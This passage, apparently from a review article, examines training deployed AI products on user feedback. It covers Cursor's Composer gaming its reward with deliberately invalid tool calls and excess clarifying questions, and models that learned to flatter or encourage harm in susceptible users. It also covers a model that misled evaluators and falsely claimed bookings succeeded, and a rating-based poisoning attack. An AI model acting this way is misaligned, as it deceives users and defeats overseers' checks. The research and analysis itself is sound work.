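Using another user's direction lowered the score by only about 32 to 72 points, though this check covered just five users. This suggests much of the improvement came from something the simulated users had in common, such as a liking for answers that had already been revised. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and a user may prefer flattery.

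Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, also leave the model unchanged but keep written notes on each user's preferences. Their program uses crude cues in the user's next message to learn which notes to put in the prompt. Words such as "redo" count against the last choice of notes, "thanks" counts for it, and a change of topic weakens either signal. In tests with simulated users, the method solved about as many tasks as a strong system that writes reflections after each session, but the users had to correct it less.

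### One piece of feedback per task

People also usually react to one attempt at a task and then move on, whereas common training methods compare several attempts at the same task. From a single score, an agent may learn that a report was poor but not what a better one would look like. Tan, Li and colleagues call this an exploration bottleneck in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (November 2026).

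Their program saves a copy of the files before the agent starts. After the user has commented, it works as follows:

1. The agent repeats the task seven times in separate copies of the saved files, without seeing the comment.
2. A frozen copy of the original model writes a marking scheme, based on the task, the attempt the user saw and the user's feedback.
3. The same frozen model marks the seven new attempts against the scheme.
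4. Training makes attempts with above-average marks more probable and the others less so.

The average excludes the user's score because the model tends to give higher scores than users do. Suppose the user gave the original attempt 0.4 and the model gives three new attempts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The new attempts average 0.8, so training discourages the 0.7 attempt. Including the user's score would lower the average to 0.7, and training would no longer discourage it.

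Tan and colleagues also prove when the extra attempts help. If the model's scores are off by at most ε, apart from any bias they all share, then the attempt it chooses is on average at most 2ε worse than the best one. The extra attempts therefore help whenever the best of them is expected to beat a single attempt by more than 2ε.

In the tests, a program with a hidden marking scheme took the user's place on 1,800 AI research tasks and 2,000 office tasks. Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small open model, then attempted 200 new tasks of each kind. Its score on the research tasks rose from 21.3 to 41.2, while a method that learned only from the attempts the user had seen reached 37.0. Its score on the office tasks rose from 40.2 to 46.8, but a system that retrieves past successes without any training reached 45.6, so the extra computation added little. General abilities such as maths and coding stayed about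 the same.

In separate short training runs of 20 steps on the research tasks, Tan and colleagues then removed half of the feedback, reduced it to a score without comments, or made it misleading with a probability of 20%, 50% or 80%. Performance declined gradually, but even at 80% the agent did better than before training and better than an agent whose marking schemes came from the task description alone.

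The agent with misleading feedback may have done better because it could draw on the original attempt when it wrote its marking scheme, which the agent it was compared with didn't have. The result therefore doesn't establish that feedback is useful even when it is mostly wrong. If the advantage did come from the attempt, the method is robust largely because it depends on the model's own judgement more than on the user's, and it would help less on tasks where the model can't recognise good work.

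## Retraining deployed products on their users' behaviour

Most of the experiments with chat replies used old logs or simulated users, so the retrained models were never given to the people whose reactions had trained them. A company with a popular product can release each retrained model to its users and learn from their reactions again. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, does this with two models. Tab predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a whole request.

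Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, describe a loop with these steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of the model.
2. The editor logs what people do with its output.
3. A data pipeline turns their reactions into rewards.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward.
5. The new version takes a set of coding tests, in case it has become worse in some unexpected way.
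6. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the loop starts again.

One round uses billions of tokens from people's work and takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

### Why the loop has to be fast

Tab learns by a policy gradient, as some of the tangram listeners did. On average, such an update points towards higher reward, but only if the suggestions came from the model being trained. Each update therefore makes the logged reactions out of date. The CerealBar follower gave less weight to outdated punishments, but weighting cannot supply users' reactions to suggestions they have never seen.

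Cursor's solution is to replace the log quickly. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million per cycle. That is more than 500 times the number of instructions in the entire CerealBar experiment.

Two other companies have measured how much fresh data helps by running A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. Nie, Guan and colleagues (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026) trained two copies of Meta's social chat model, one on conversations from its latest version and the other on conversations from earlier versions. Among people who used the chat at all, the copy trained on the newer conversations got 10.6% more use.

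The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar test at Kuaishou, a Chinese video service with 400 million daily users. When the new recommender learned only from reactions to videos that an older system had chosen, people watched 0.9% fewer videos and wrote 5.0% fewer comments than with the previous recommender. When the same amount of training data included reactions to the new recommender's own choices, they watched 0.7% more videos and wrote 6.4% more comments.

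### Tab and the option of suggesting nothing

If Tab earned a point for every accepted suggestion and lost nothing for rejected ones, it would learn to interrupt at every keystroke. Cursor's engineers therefore gave rejection a cost. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

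0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it is worth showing only if p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the length of a suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had earlier used a separate filter for this purpose. It estimated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. With Tab, the model that writes the suggestions also learns when not to make one.

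The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the gain came from making fewer bad ones. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 25%, users would have accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 75. The new model would make 79 suggestions instead, and users would accept 25 and reject 54.

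Acceptance is also a limited guide to a suggestion's quality, because programmers often accept code and then rewrite it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rewritten code instead. Its program, which Tencent Cloud developers use, records the text before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion. When the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, the program takes the code now between the two as the right answer. A language model trims this to the length of a single suggestion. Training on these corrections raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method assumes that people fix mistakes before they move on, which is more plausible for professional programmers than for most chatbot users.

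### How Composer gamed its reward

Cursor's reward for Composer has to cover much more than one keypress. Cursor trained a version on live use and tested it with people who let the editor choose their model. This version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor's post gives no starting rates or margins of error. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may itself have prevented some complaints. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has checked it.

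Jackson and colleagues report two ways in which Composer raised its reward without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests that the model writes to read a file or run a command. The training program at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

Suppose, for example, that Composer succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time, and that the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt then gets an average reward of −0.6, so training makes attempts less probable. Broken calls never enter the data, so training doesn't penalize them, and they gain some of the probability that attempts lose. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call gets a reward of −1, a real attempt is the better choice,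 because its average is −0.6.

In the other case, Composer could avoid being penalised for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Such questions are often useful, but the reward never penalised asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, though the post doesn't describe the change.

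Tab also receives no reward when it suggests nothing, but this is harmless because the programmer just keeps typing. When Composer does nothing, the user is still waiting for the change they asked for.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live training but also harder to get away with. They reason that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done, so each hack amounts to a bug report. This is partly right, since users may well notice, but their displeasure corrects the model only if it enters the reward. In both cases the reward had a gap where the model misbehaved, and the engineers had to find it themselves.

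Live training is also still only one of several ways to improve a deployed product. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it credited the improvement to more training, more complex training environments and new learning methods.

### Meta's chat characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between early 2024 and spring 2025, Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions of the model behind these characters, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1. Eight came out after the public launch in July 2024, three to six weeks apart.

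The aim was engagement, measured by breadth and depth in week-long A/B tests. Breadth is the average share of the test period in which people were active. Depth is the average amount of use among those who used the characters at all. Depth can rise because lighter users leave, so the two measures need to be read together. For example, if one person sends ten messages and another sends two, the average is six, but if the second person gives up, it rises to ten.

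As with GPT-3, the main reward in this system comes from a model trained on paid annotators' comparisons, not from users' reactions. However, many of the answers the annotators compare belong to real users' conversations, and users also provide the final evaluation through the A/B tests.

Before a release, the team checks how often the reward model prefers the new version's answer to the old version's. It calculates this win rate on conversations with users and, separately, on internal conversations with staff and contractors. The eight public versions compare as follows:

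| Version | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
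| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements, although version 8 rose on only one measure and neither of its changes was statistically significant. The exception is version 12, which the reward model scored higher than any other version but people used less. They attribute this to training, which they say had pushed the model towards kinds of answers that the reward model could no longer score reliably. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports the same gap in another kind of *deep learning* system, a commercial recommender that improved on some of its reward model's measures but showed no significant change in engagement in a live test.

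After version 12, the team adopted a rule that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The table only weakly supports this rule, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% and were among the most successful. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 followed the rule, but version 14's win rate contradicts this. The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. The team now monitors this gap too, but one failure is too little evidence to set either limit precisely.

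#### Why not reward thumbs-up directly?

The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give an answer a thumbs-up. These predictions mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which version was better. But the team decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer. A model trained on thumbs therefore favours long answers over questions.
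- People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, among thanks and goodbyes, so the reward favours flattery, as it did in a version of ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between romantic role play and image requests, for example. A predictor can do well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer.
- The predictors rely too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest answer.

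The first problem is the opposite of the one with Composer, which asked too many questions because it was not penalised for asking. Both problems come from assigning credit to each answer separately, when the benefit of a question appears only later.

The team gave the predicted reactions a smaller role. A model writes several answers to a user's message, the predictions help rank them, and the program keeps the best-scoring answer as an example to imitate. Because the program chooses among only a few answers, it is less likely to exploit the predictors' weaknesses.

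A model trained on logged conversations can also relearn habits from its own earlier answers. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text the reward model saw, so that emojis could not earn a reward directly. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the emojis in earlier parts of the conversations. The team now cleans the conversations as well as the reward model's input.

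### A recommender that learns from watch time

OneRec-V2 chooses short videos for Kuaishou's users, and its main reward comes from how long they watch. Raw watch time would favour long videos, so the system compares each view with the same person's earlier views of videos of similar length. If someone watches a one-minute video for longer than 90% of those earlier views, the score is 0.9. Views with scores in the top quarter of each batch count as +1, views where the user pressed "dislike" count as −1, and the system ignores the rest.

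As in CerealBar, negative rewards can make training unstable. The gradient of log π contains the factor 1/π, so a disliked video that the model would recommend with a probability of 0.001 gets a factor of 1,000, although its probability can hardly fall any further. Kuaishou can't use CerealBar's remedy for videos that the older recommender chose, because it can't obtain the probabilities of those choices. OneRec-V2 therefore limits the factor for disliked videos to 1/(1 − π), which is about 1 in this example.

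The Kuaishou team compared this reward with a learned reward model that combines several goals, and with a mixture of the two. Changes are relative to the previous recommender, on the main app:

| Measure | Reward model | Users' signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

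Direct signals did better than the reward model on time in the app, which the company regards as the most important measure. They also led on this measure in a lighter version of the app (0.213% against 0.163%). The lead is small, and the report gives no margins of error. The reward model did much better on likes, follows and comments. The comparison was also slightly unequal, because limited computing power meant the reward model could score new recommendations for only 1% of users.

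### Why the two companies reached different conclusions

Meta and Kuaishou both tested training on user signals, but Meta used predicted reactions and Kuaishou used observed ones. Meta's chat model writes new answers during training that no user sees, so a program has to predict how people would have reacted, and the chat model can exploit that program's mistakes. Kuaishou rewards videos that people actually watched, so its system doesn't need to predict their reactions. Cursor also uses observed reactions, which is another reason for its fast releases.

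Feedback is also harder to trace to a specific output when the interaction is long. A viewer who keeps watching is responding to the video on the screen, and a programmer who presses Tab is accepting the suggestion in front of them. But a thumbs-up at the end of a long chat could be about any of the answers, or about the mood of the conversation. Composer falls in between, because its users usually react to an edit within an hour.

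The companies also define success differently. Watch time is almost the same as time in the app, so a system trained on watch time should do well on time in the app. The reward model leads on comments for a similar reason, since its score includes other goals. Meta's target is whether people return and how much they chat, and a thumbs-up is less closely related to that.

Finally, a recommender can only choose among existing videos, while a chat model can write anything that gets a reaction, including a flattering goodbye. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* claims that real feedback avoids reward hacking. This may hold fairly well for Kuaishou, but Composer is a clear counterexample.

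Some systems learn from both the final outcome and what users say. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a shopping assistant for the Chinese retailer JD.com. The assistant gets a larger reward the higher it ranks the product the customer bought, and then learns from customers' objections by self-distillation. Purchases provide a reward only in sessions that ended in a sale, so the assistant needs the objections to learn from its failures. It was tested on logs of real customers' sessions, not with live customers.

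A reward based on individual viewers' reactions can also miss effects on other people. When Kuaishou sent all requests in a test group to OneRec-V2, likes, follows and comments rose by 13% to 29%, but views of new videos without an audience fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on the lighter one. Viewers cannot react to videos they were never shown, so the reward cannot measure the harm to the people who made those videos.

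### How far to trust the companies' figures

All these results come from companies reporting on their own products, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments without millions of users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to rebuild Tab's loop. The team had too few real users, so it used a language model to score the suggestions out of 10. A small coding model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above that of a model about 20 times its size. This confirms that the training software works, but it doesn't show that programmers' reactions are a good reward.

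How often users dismiss GitHub Copilot's code suggestions can depend on the editor as well as the model. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a language model grades the newer Copilot model's suggestions during training, and A/B tests with users help decide which version to release. In one test, users dismissed 12.24% more suggestions than before with the new model alone, but 10.06% fewer when it was combined with four changes to the editor. One of these changes, which stops ignored suggestions from reappearing, cut dismissals by 22.40% with no change to the model. A company that trained a model on dismissals would have to keep the effects of editor changes out of the reward.

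In September 2026, Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* announced "measurable improvements in user satisfaction". According to the technical report that followed in November, however, the 10.06% drop was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures tested, and 22 of 25 people in an internal survey had noticed no difference.

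Successful commercial uses also tend to be narrow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies usually let the learner control one component of an existing system, and do so more often where decisions are frequent and feedback comes quickly. Tab and OneRec-V2 fit that description better than Composer or Meta's characters.

### What users are told and can refuse

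Cursor's users can opt out of training by turning on Privacy Mode, according to the company's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. If they turn it off, Cursor may store and train on their code, prompts and "editor actions", which presumably include accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Cursor's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, rules out training on what users type or on the suggestions they get unless the material is flagged for security review, users report it, or they have explicitly agreed. The two documents are consistent if turning off Privacy Mode counts as explicit agreement.

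Companies that make other coding tools have different rules for training on users' data. Anthropic's *Data policies* let consumers choose whether their chats and coding sessions train its models, and change their choice later. Anthropic doesn't train on commercial customers' code or prompts unless they opt in. At JetBrains, which makes programming tools, an organisation's data-sharing setting overrides an employee's. People with a non-commercial licence who have opted out of detailed data sharing must opt out again on every new machine.

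What a model learns depends on which users let their data be used for training. If companies with confidential code turn on Cursor's Privacy Mode more often than hobbyists do, Tab and Composer will learn disproportionately from hobbyists' habits.

Nie and colleagues describe filters that remove identifying information from Meta's chats before annotators see them or training begins. Neither their paper nor the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* mentions what users were told about training or whether they could refuse.

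## When the agent learns to influence the people who judge it

Composer raised its reward by exploiting gaps in Cursor's scoring rules. When the reward is a person's reaction, an agent can also exploit the person. People's reactions depend on their beliefs, moods and wishes as well as on what the agent did, so an agent can raise its reward by doing better work or by changing how people react to its work.

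Suppose a program plays a puzzle game with someone who wants to get better at hard levels. The player praises the program after 90% of wins and 10% of defeats. On hard levels the pair wins 40% of the time, so praise follows 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of rounds. On easy levels they win 95% of the time, and praise follows 86% of rounds. Training on this praise will therefore teach the program to steer the player towards easy levels, although the player learns nothing there.

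The program could influence the player in four ways:

- Pleasing: it sets up easy wins, or compliments a poor move.
- Misleading: it makes a mistake and blames bad luck.
- Exploiting a few susceptible people: it flatters only the players who respond to flattery.
- Changing what people want: after months of easy wins, the player no longer cares about hard levels.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses "feedback gaming" for an agent's exploitation of flaws in people's judgement, and "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in people, such as new preferences. People can also change without tampering. CerealBar's leaders, for example, changed how they wrote just by getting used to the follower.

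### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a model pleasing its users comes from ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy.

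The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The account describes no test with only the ratings removed, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

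OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the answers.

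By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and try some versions on volunteers first. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

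Training on human approval can make a model more or less sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among the highest-reward answers than among the model's answers overall. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, but in 40% of its highest-reward ones. Favouring high rewards then pushes the 20% up towards 40%. If only 10% of the highest-reward answers agreed, the same training would reduce agreement.

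The effect is hard to measure because many tests only count how often a model gives up its answer when a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may do this because the user's claim influences it strongly or because it had low confidence in its answer. The later stages of training mostly affect that confidence, which may partly explain why studies disagree about whether this training causes sycophancy.

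### Harming only the users who reward it

Williams and colleagues wanted to know how far such behaviour could go. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Talks about a temptation, such as drugs or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
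| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree, however extreme the view |

Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The program trained on both with KTO, one of the methods from the tangram game, and then collected new conversations. The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

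At first, all the users rewarded harmful replies. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of users susceptible in this way. The model could read notes on each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the notes didn't say that these users were gullible.

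The training method helps explain why so few users were enough. A round contained 160 conversations, ten of which became positive examples. With 2% of users susceptible, about three of those conversations would involve a susceptible user. If harmful encouragement earned top ratings in all three, those conversations would make up nearly a third of the positive examples.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harm, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the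 plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as the original model. Its written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

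Parts of the set-up are artificial. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting the harmful choice always leads to a good experience. Williams and colleagues reply that the danger would arise even if only a small minority of real users gave such feedback. That is plausible, but no one has tested it on live users, and such a test would be hard to justify ethically.

### Replications on other models

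*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings using 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were susceptible. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited these users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). In the advice and politics settings, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72).

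The therapy and advice settings seem too similar to produce opposite results, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. Larger models also seem better at noticing when someone's writing style suggests they want validation. When the team removed this cue as well, the advice results came close to the therapy results. So larger models respond more to an explicit reason for caution, but they also pick up subtler signs of who can be pleased. This test is broader than the original, but it doesn't cover recent systems, since the models date from 2023 and 2024.

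A newer model, Qwen3-30B, behaves similarly. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) gave it summaries of each user's past conversations, which revealed whether the user trusted or doubted AI. The reward was higher for agreeing with trusting users' delusions and for giving sceptics sensible answers. The trained model learned to treat the two groups differently, and rarely explained why in its reasoning. Carroll also co-led the 2024 study, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

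In all these experiments, the model could identify susceptible users. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when it can't. The team used RLVER, which trains chatbots on the emotional reactions of simulated users. In RLVER's standard mix, 24.6% of these users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The team varied this share from 0% to 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

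Before training, the model told 34% of the posters who were at fault that they weren't. This figure rose by three to four points for each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training, and didn't change when there were none. With the standard mix, the model also cleared more of the posters who weren't at fault, up from 61% to between 67% and 78%, so it could still distinguish the two groups but had lowered its standard for both. Asking to be told if they were wrong barely helped the posters at fault. The share cleared rose by 11 points when they asked and by 13 when they made no request.

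When the model could see each user's goal during training, it behaved like the one in the therapy experiment. It told at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation that they were not at fault, whether or not they were, and it was stricter than before with other posters who were at fault. Hiding users' traits from a model therefore prevents it from singling people out, but leads it to flatter people who never wanted flattery.

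### Users who abuse the feedback

People can also influence the agent on purpose. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and it soon began posting abusive messages. PCWorld reported that Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that came within 24 hours of the launch. He didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it learned the phrases it repeated, but this is a guess. Tay is therefore a good example of hostile users, though it provides only weak evidence about learning from them.

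*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and state either a falsehood or the truth, depending on the result, then gives the falsehood a thumbs-up and the truth a thumbs-down. The coin flip matters because a user can't rate an answer the model never gives, and praise can't make an answer more likely if the model always gives it.

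The team mixed such ratings with ordinary ones and trained a model called Zephyr-7B with KTO:

| Planted content | Hostile ratings | Ordinary ratings | Test | Share of poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, the "wag" | 200 | 1,800 | Two choices | 65% |
| False financial news | 100 | 10,000 | Two choices | 73% |
| Code that skips a security check | 200 | 1,800 | Open request | 60% |
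| False facts | 5,000 | 5,000 | Open question | 16% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the wag 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. About 100 hostile ratings were enough for a clear effect, even among 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share, probably because they all push in one direction while ordinary ratings are mostly about other things. A large user base therefore protects a product less than one might expect.

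The false facts seldom appeared when the model had to answer without a list of choices, and in smaller tests of this kind they didn't appear at all. Insecure code was easier to plant, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely. The effect was also much weaker with DPO than with KTO, at about 11% on the two-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues simulated the ratings and couldn't test commercial companies' defences. One defence is to limit how much any account can contribute, much as Cobot's designers kept User M from dominating what it learned, though an attacker can open more accounts.

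### When users notice failed work

Cursor's argument that real users notice failed work holds better for some tasks than for others, depending on when a failure becomes visible:

| Task | When the user can see a failure | Does the reaction correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking tangrams | At once, in red | Yes |
| Writing code | When it runs, or months later | For obvious faults |
| Booking a flight | At the airport | Only if the rating comes afterwards |
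| Health or money advice | Much later, among many other causes | Rarely |
| Companionship | Perhaps never | No |
| Persuasion | Never, if it works | No |

Even code gives people less protection than Cursor's argument suggests. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people to check work a model produced before and after training, with more money for correct judgements. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Thirty-five other people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long text.

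After training, the students' approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were correct hardly more often. The share of wrong programs that the students approved rose by 18.3 points. On the questions about texts, with one of two reward models, people approved 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write code that was harder to read but passed simple tests. The programming reward partly explains these results, since it required a program to pass only the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose that rule because it resembled how their evaluators checked code.

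Programmers who use code for weeks will find faults that these evaluators missed, so Cursor's argument is stronger for working programmers than for paid judges. But a fault that appears after a month comes too late for a system that retrains within hours. Beginners are also less able to spot faults. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compares a chatbot that always echoes novices' mistaken beliefs with one that corrects them.

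Recognising flattery doesn't always protect people from it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports that, in a focus group on emotional support from chatbots, participants who noticed overt sycophancy still felt drawn to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some users who stopped chatting with the program and kept it for practical tasks, and another who wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." If people who dislike flattery stop chatting, more of the remaining feedback comes from people who accept it, so the training signal could get worse even if nobody changes their mind about flattery.

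When an agent is rewarded for persuading people, the reaction that earns the reward can itself be the harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Llama misdescribed products in 2.6% of its sales pitches after training, up from 2.3%. Real people didn't penalise the change, preferring the trained model's pitches to the original's in 56% of 925 comparisons. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. Training for approval usually increased deception in these tests, but not always, and some increases were small.

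### Changing what people want

None of these experiments shows an agent changing people's lasting preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses that possibility mathematically. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function, but in the paper's model the reward function can change over time, and the agent's actions can affect how it changes.

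Deciding which preferences should count is difficult. If the puzzle program has to satisfy the player's original wish for hard levels, it may resist a change the player would welcome, such as a new taste for relaxed play. But if the program has to satisfy whatever the player wants at the end, it is rewarded for making the player easy to please. The paper compares eight definitions of what an agent should aim for, and each one either allows unwanted influence or makes the agent too cautious.

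Limiting how far ahead the agent looks helps somewhat, because an agent with a discount factor of zero has no reason to change someone today to win approval next month. But this doesn't prevent flattery or lies that win approval immediately. All the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues found occurred in conversations where the model replied only once or twice.

### Remedies

#### Waiting for the outcome

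If people praise bad advice because they can't yet see its results, they could rate it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot in *RLHS*. The chatbot can see the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough is worth 0.8.

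When simulated customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. In the second version, customers gave their ratings only after another model had simulated what happened after the purchase. Satisfaction and real value both rose. The simulation doesn't use what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve its ratings by distorting the simulation, even if the simulation is inaccurate. In a study with real people, the chatbot trained this way also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction.

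This is the most convincing remedy for misleading advice, but it works only when a program can simulate the outcome or a company can wait for it. It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but much harder to say what a good outcome would be after a year of talking to an artificial companion.

#### Independent raters

The model has no information about a paid rater who never talks to it, so it can't adapt its behaviour to that person's particular weaknesses as it could to a user's. It can still learn what fools raters in general, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

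Raters also need to be independent of the user's reaction. In one version of the Reddit experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulated user's emotion score with a rating by another model, which wasn't told what the user wanted. Among posters at fault who asked for honesty, increasing the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% still raised clearance by 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The rater received the whole conversation, including the user's pleased or annoyed replies, which probably revealed the user's preference.

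#### Limits on training

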